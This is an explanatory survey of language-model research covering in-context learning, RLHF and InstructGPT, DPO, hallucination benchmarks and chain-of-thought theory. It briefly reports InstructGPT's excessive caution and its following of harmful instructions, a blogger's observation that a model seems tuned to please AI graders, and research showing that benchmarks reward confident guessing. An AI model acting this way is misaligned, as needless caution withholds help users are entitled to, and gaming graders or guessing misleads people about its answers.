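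In 2022, Min and colleagues tested a related idea on real models, including GPT-3. They replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy usually fell by only a few percentage points. The examples still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of the answer. So for these tasks, the models had already learned how inputs and labels went together. But the tests covered only classification and multiple-choice questions, many of them familiar from ordinary text.

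Also in 2022, Garg and colleagues made sure that the model could not simply recognise a familiar task. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of inputs and outputs, using a new random linear function of 20 variables for each sequence. Given enough examples of a function it had never seen, a transformer predicted further outputs about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method. It had learned a procedure for finding linear functions. This showed that a transformer can learn a new rule from a prompt, but it did not show that language models do so, because these transformers were trained only on problems of this kind.

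Von Oswald and colleagues showed how attention could carry out such a procedure. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the aim is to find weights w for which w · xᵢ is close to yᵢ. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from some weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from w = 0 with squared error and a step size of η, the first step gives:

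w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then:

w · x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is attention without softmax, where x is the query, the earlier inputs are the keys and their outputs are the values. For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule "double the input", and the step size is 0.1, then w is 1 after one step and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. A second step, which another layer could carry out, raises the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring it closer to the right answer, 6. The model's parameters never change, because w exists only in the vectors the model computes while reading the prompt. When von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers of this kind on such problems, the layers behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. Language models use softmax and are trained on text, so they may do something quite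 different.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) tested real models on prompts whose examples had consistently reversed labels, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest models followed the reversed labels often enough that their accuracy against the true labels fell well below chance. They could also learn to use meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar".

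This is hard to explain if examples only identify a task the model already knows, unless "give the opposite answer" counts as such a task. But it can be consistent with Min and colleagues' findings. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so a model can do no better than rely on prior knowledge, whereas reversed labels follow a rule. The most likely explanation is that large models both recognize known tasks and learn new rules from the examples, and that prior knowledge has more influence when the examples are inconsistent or the model is small.

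### Mechanisms in larger models

Later work has also weakened the case for induction heads as the main mechanism. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that carry a compact representation of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When researchers average the outputs of these heads over many few-shot prompts and add the result to the model's calculation for a prompt without examples, the model tends to do the task.

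Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They removed up to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy far more than removing induction heads. Some heads score highly on both measures, so they repeated the test while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind in place. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

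The apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes mostly from the two meanings of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy with examples in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues had, while Olsson and colleagues measured how loss falls over the course of a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used the second measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Induction heads may still be a step towards function-vector heads, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training and none changed in the opposite direction. The largest model in the study was far smaller than GPT-3, so the balance could differ in today's leading models.

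In-context learning seems to generalise further when the training is more varied. In *When Can In-Context Learning Generalize Out of Task Distribution?* (2025), Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions from a limited range. When the range was narrow, the models could learn only similar functions from a prompt, but once it was wide enough, they could learn every kind of linear function. This may help explain why a model trained on the variety of text on the web can handle unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the variety of tasks in ordinary text. Most such experiments use transformers, although *Nested Learning* (2025) points out that the original idea of in-context learning applies to any language model.

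Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied why models sometimes follow a rule in the prompt and sometimes contradict the evidence there. They found that a model can represent the role of a passage internally without that reliably affecting its answer. The role has much influence only if its contributions to the output are large enough and mostly push in the same direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

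## Training models on human preferences, from 2017

GPT-3 could do many tasks with the right prompt, but it often failed to follow a plain request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) addresses this by training a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it in 2017 for video games and simulated robots, and soon applied it to text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

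### Predicting text and following instructions

GPT-3 was trained largely on web pages, where the text after a request is often not an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it produced four multiple-choice options and chose none of them, although on other attempts it answered correctly about half the time.

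These are reasonable predictions, because writing assignments often come in lists and questions about code appear in exams. GPT-3 had been trained to predict such text, so making it a better predictor would not necessarily make it more helpful. Including solved examples in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue with an answer, but users have to write them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

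Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. The reward is easy to define in a game with a score, but nobody has a formula for how good a summary is or how helpful an answer is.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgements. People watched pairs of clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. The clips lasted only one or two seconds, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). A neural network, the reward model, learned to score behaviour so that the preferred clips got higher totals. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula that connects scores to choices, a standard one for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry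 model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the clips' total scores. If they are 3 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives higher probabilities to the choices people made, while reinforcement learning trains the program to get high scores from the reward model. To save effort, Christiano and colleagues asked people about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most.

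The program learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true score. People judged less than 1% of its behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new movements.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They started with a language model fine-tuned on existing summaries, had people choose the better of two summaries of a post, and trained a reward model on the choices. They then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model.

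### The three steps of InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might request. Most of its prompts came from people trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 46% of the customers' prompts were requests for a piece of text such as a story, 12% were general questions, and 11% were requests for ideas.

1. **Demonstrations.** Hired workers, known as labellers, wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with the usual next-token loss.
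2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from the models. The rankings trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, and PPO trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model. This step needed no new human judgements.

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, with y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the other, the loss is:

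loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so this is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and training on them as separate examples made the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the loss over them.

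The third step maximises this objective:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(t)]

E is an average, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model from the first step. The first average is over customers' prompts and the model's answers, and the second is over passages t of GPT-3's original training text.

The term with β penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, π₀. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under π₀ loses 2.3β points of reward. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people think, and it may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it trained on. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning can find answers that score well but people would dislike. The term with γ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

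For the largest model, the first and third steps together used less than 2% of the compute of GPT-3's pretraining.

### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than prompting, and adding reinforcement learning gave the best results. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

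Labellers judged how well each output served a customer's request, and GPT-3's most obvious fault was that its outputs were often not answers at all. Their preference for the small model therefore does not mean that it contained more knowledge than GPT-3.

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. They were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia who had done well on a screening test, which included recognising harmful text. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeller. The same people helped judge the finished models, which could have biased the results towards InstructGPT. A separate group who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did, although they came from the same two suppliers.

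The model that Ouyang and colleagues trained reflected the preferences of the labellers, of the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions, and of customers from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. They did not claim to have captured human values in general.

### Costs and mistakes

At first, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 on several benchmarks, including SQuAD, DROP, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending. The researchers called this an "alignment tax". The γ term, which adds simultaneous training on some of the original text, reduced all of these declines and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on the other three. Strengthening the drift penalty instead lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

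InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, about the same amount without that instruction, and much more when told to be toxic. Labellers had put helpfulness first during training. Later methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used much less human labelling to train models to avoid harmful answers.

Some of the remaining mistakes may have come from the human feedback. When asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, InstructGPT generated an answer claiming that the result could not be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that they had caused this excessive caution by telling labellers to reward humility. The model also accepted false premises. When asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

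Working out what a user wants is still a problem in late 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand the request. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's judgement, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

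### FLAN and direct preference optimisation

Google had already shown that a model could learn to follow instructions without preference data. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task left out of its training. When neither model had examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ANLI, one of GPT-3's weak points, FLAN without examples did far better than GPT-3 with them.

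Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to this model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in benchmarks because a program can mark them, made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison used prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT, so it measures how well the models did what those customers wanted rather than how well they follow every kind of instruction.

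Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Without the γ term, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

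r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the language model π in place of π* leaves a loss that contains no reward model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)))

At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.41. In effect, the language model's own probabilities serve as the reward.

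According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the method matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO, with hardly any tuning. That simplicity helps explain why the paper appears on recent reading lists. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether the method handles unfamiliar prompts as well as a separate reward model does, and whether it also over-optimises.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It trained the model with the same method as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. ChatGPT was free to try, and because it worked as a chat, people who knew nothing about prompting could ask for something in ordinary words and then ask for changes. More than a million people signed up within five days.

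Preference training had existed for years, and InstructGPT had been available to paying developers since January 2022. With ChatGPT, the general public saw how much difference the method made, and other companies soon built similar assistants. Preference training became a normal stage between pretraining and release. For mathematics and programming, developers later added reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, so the reward does not depend on anyone's preference.

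### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. For example, a model asked for the birthday of a little-known person may give an exact date that is wrong. The wide use of chatbots made this a serious problem, because users often cannot tell such an answer from a correct one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that both training and testing reward guessing. The first half of the argument concerns pretraining and compares writing text with sorting statements into true and false. A model that gave high probability only to true statements could sort statements by their probabilities. If the training text offers no way to tell true statements from false ones, no model can sort them reliably, and a model trained to match the text will produce some false ones. For example, a model can learn the patterns of spelling,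 but there is no pattern from which it could learn a birthday that the text mentions once or never.

The second half explains why later training has not removed the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point penalty, the threshold would be 75%.

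Kalai and colleagues therefore want the benchmarks that dominate rankings to change their scoring. They think separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because developers would still optimise for the main benchmarks. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how far it explains real models' behaviour depends on how developers train them. InstructGPT's excessive caution is a small piece of evidence for their explanation, since it suggests that a different reward can produce the opposite fault.

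Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models hallucinate. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. When the models judged those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The wrong answer had led them to make claims that they could identify as false.

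### Measuring how often models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions from six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 50% means that when a model fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one half the time. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is not the percentage of all answers that are wrong. The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

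The table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The shares of wrong answers and Claude's share of right answers are approximate, calculated from the firm's other figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

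OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 59% in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol reached 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so greater knowledge did not make it less likely to guess.

A low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the previous version of the test, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results on that version for two leading models. Argon had a rate of 15% and got 50% of the questions right, while GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% and got 63% right, so their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. Which model is better depends on how much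 harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

The October update removed questions that had become too easy. Removing them should hardly change the hallucination rate, and Astra's barely moved, so the update does not explain why Argon's fell from 15% to 4%.

The rate varies widely among Google's models. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that an earlier one, Gemini 3 Flash, had a rate of 91% on the previous version of the test. The test now counts towards Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, and the firm credited part of Argon's rise in that ranking to fewer hallucinations. Developers who care about the ranking therefore have some reason to train models to admit ignorance, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended, though OpenAI's newer models have moved the other way.

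## Reasoning written out step by step, from 2020

Preference training made GPT-3 better at following requests, but problems that take several steps remained hard for it. In 2020, some users noticed that GPT-3 solved more problems when it wrote out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that a few worked solutions in the prompt could triple a large model's score on school mathematics. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, build on this work.

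### Written steps before 2022

Researchers first put written steps into training data. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra questions with answers and rationales that derive each answer in small steps, using words and formulas. Without rationales, a model has to discover the whole calculation from the question and the final number. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added human explanations to a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and trained models to output explanations as well as labels. Both projects needed people to write many explanations.

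According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, people with early access to GPT-3, some of them through the text adventure game AI Dungeon, discovered in July 2020 that a prompt alone could get it to reason in steps. GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, but it could solve them when a character in a fictional dialogue worked through them step by step. In its paper, OpenAI had tested the model's arithmetic by asking for the answer directly. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, though their examples could not show how reliably it worked.

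In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of written steps, which they called a scratchpad. They suspected that transformers struggle with long sums because they must produce the answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. For 29 + 57, their training text showed the method taught in school: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, so the answer is 86.

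The researchers fine-tuned models of up to a billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems using numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out their steps in a scratchpad learned to add, and larger ones also got better at adding nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were not in the training data. Models trained only on answers failed at both. Models trained with the scratchpad and then retrained to answer directly did no better than models that had never used one, so the benefit came from writing the steps while solving the problem.

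The same researchers tested models on evaluating polynomials and on predicting the output of Python programs:

| Task | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple generated programs, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Programs written by people, 374 training tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |

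When training data was scarce, the scratchpad made results worse on human-written programs, probably because the model also had to learn to record every line of a program's execution. With more data, the scratchpad score rose to 26.6%. Nye and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a next step, rewarding the model for right answers instead of giving it scratchpads to copy. Developers later trained reasoning models in much this way.

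### One problem prompted two ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a method that needed no further training. The prompt contained a few solved problems, as in the GPT-3 paper, but each solution included the reasoning.

In the paper's example, the solved problem is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The new problem is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The table shortens the wording.

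| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solution given for Roger | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| Model's output for the cafeteria | The answer is 27. | It had 23 apples and used 20, which leaves 3. It bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

Earlier systems that explained their answers usually gave the explanation with the answer or after it. When a model reasons step by step, the reasoning has to come first, because it can't affect an answer the model has already written.

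### Scores on GSM8K

Much of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem takes between two and eight steps. The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty is mostly in working out what to calculate. Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples by hand and used them in every prompt. These are the percentages of problems solved:

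| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| InstructGPT | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
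| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 56.9% narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on thousands of GSM8K problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that judged its solutions. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, did better than PaLM, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%.

Small models did slightly worse with a chain of thought than without one. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, but a chain of thought already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

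The gains were largest on problems with several steps. PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without written reasoning, while its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. Connecting PaLM to a calculator that redid its written sums raised its GSM8K score only to 58.6%, so most of its remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in nearly all of them. One exception was its solution to a problem in which a third of 36 penguins went swimming and another third went to eat. LaMDA calculated that each third was 12 and correctly gave 12 as the number left, but it never subtracted the penguins that had gone. Of 50 solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with only an arithmetic slip or one missing step.

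To find out why the method worked, they changed the solved examples in three ways. LaMDA's largest version gave these results on GSM8K:

| Solutions in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% |

The row of dots, as long as the equation for the problem, gave the model extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results to build on. Putting the reasoning after the answer tested whether worked solutions merely help a model draw on relevant knowledge. Neither change improved on the ordinary prompt, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer. Equations alone did help on easier problem sets, where the wording of a question translates directly into an equation.

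The choice of examples also mattered. Chain-of-thought prompts from different writers and sources all beat the ordinary prompt, but their scores ranged from 11.1% to 17.6%. On a task that required tracking a coin through several flips, one writer's examples led to a score of 99.6% and another's to 71.4%.

### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed that large models could write useful reasoning steps without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then fed this reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer.

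Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, with no solved examples, raised an InstructGPT model's GSM8K score from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples without reasoning gave 15.6%, and eight with reasoning gave 48.7%. The model could therefore already write useful steps, and much of the benefit of worked examples came from prompting it to do so. InstructGPT's instruction training might have made it unusually responsive to such a request, but PaLM, which had no such training, improved from 12.5% to 43.0%.

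Some of the other reported gains depend on how the comparison is set up. On coin flips, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but wording the request for an answer differently raised the score without written steps to 53.8%, close to guessing. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

### Voting among several solutions

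A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and early experiments generated only one per problem, always picking the most probable next token. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model generate 40 solutions to each problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differed. They then ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency.

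Suppose 40% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 15%. Among 40 solutions, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong one gets about 6 at most, so the vote is nearly always right. If the other 60% all gave the same wrong answer, the vote would usually be wrong. The method therefore relies on correct solutions agreeing with one another more than mistaken ones do.

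On GSM8K they mostly did, and the weakest model gained least:

| Model | One solution | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

Giving more weight to solutions to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities made no difference, with a score of 74.1%. The probabilities were almost equal, so they did little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Self-consistency needs no further training, but it requires generating 40 times as much text as a single solution and works only if a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers.

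### How errors multiply

Chains of thought work partly because they replace one hard prediction with several easier ones. Gwern gives the example of a five-step problem in which every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it solves the problem 95% of the time. Writing out the steps can improve accuracy this much because each step is a small, familiar task, such as a single addition. Small models make so many mistakes per step that writing more steps hardly helps them.

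By the same calculation, a model with 99% accuracy per step would complete a 100-step problem without a mistake only 37% of the time, and it would need 99.9% accuracy per step to reach 90%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists unreliability over long sequences among the weaknesses of scratchpads. It also points out that a single chain of thought keeps no alternatives to return to when a line of reasoning fails.

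Written steps may also bring useful facts into the context. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) discusses this explanation and describes the mechanism as not fully understood.

### What a transformer can compute without written steps

A second reason is the network's design. A transformer with 12 layers does 12 rounds of attention and feed-forward calculation before it outputs each token, whether the question has ten words or a thousand. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so the network can do a lot of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

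Suppose five people sitting in five chairs swap places many times, and a model has to work out where one of them ends up. It can follow the swaps in order and write down the person's chair after each one. Each new token then depends only on the last chair written and the next swap, which is a small calculation. The written token becomes part of the input, so the network can start again from its first layer with the result so far. A row of dots can't carry that result forward, because the dots are the same whatever the network has calculated.

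Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, each gate has only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most experts believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰.

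A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, if the numbers inside it have about log n digits for an input of length n. The problem of the five chairs is among the hardest in NC¹. If the two classes differ, no transformer can solve it directly for every number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written tokens:

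| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, about log n bits |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the chairs |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n |

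They found no concrete problem for which log n tokens would help. The general result, for t written tokens, is:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t written tokens. TIME(t) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory. The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

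To prove the left-hand part, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there. However, attention computes averages instead of sums, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and 3/20 after twenty. The construction therefore pairs each average with 1/10 or 1/20 and rescales the pair to a standard length. This makes (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) identical, so the attention step can match them.

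In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how transformers evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly answer every problem of either kind unless its size grows extremely fast with the length of the problem. But a transformer of constant size can solve them by writing out the steps, with five layers for expressions and four for equations.

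They also trained transformers on these tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on written solutions learned all four tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training. The experiments are useful support because the theorems prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step.

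Later theory has not changed the result. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues showing that written steps also help when the numbers inside the network have a fixed number of digits. These limits concern inputs of unlimited length, so a model with many layers may well solve short problems of the same kind without written steps.

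### The assumptions after autumn 2026

The claims that transformers need written steps depend on unproved hypotheses about complexity, unlike the proofs that written steps are sufficient. In autumn 2026, AI-generated results refuted several hypotheses that experts had long relied on.

The assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ was not disproved in October. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong version were, but the theorems do not use either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) catalogues the results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released that month. One shows that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory, but none decides whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

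The November proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns computations built only from addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the ordinary complexity classes. Merrill and Sabharwal also rely on the unproved assumptions that the larger classes NL and P contain problems outside TC⁰ and outside the class of problems solvable with log n memory.

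One of their assumptions is that no computer can recognise all context-free languages, a class of formal languages, in roughly n² time. They show that, if so, about n written tokens are not enough for some of these languages. The best known methods are as fast as matrix multiplication, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports that OpenAI's model reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication from about 2.37 to 2.25. The assumption survives because the exponent is still above 2, but the gap is about a third smaller.

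### Mathematics and other subjects

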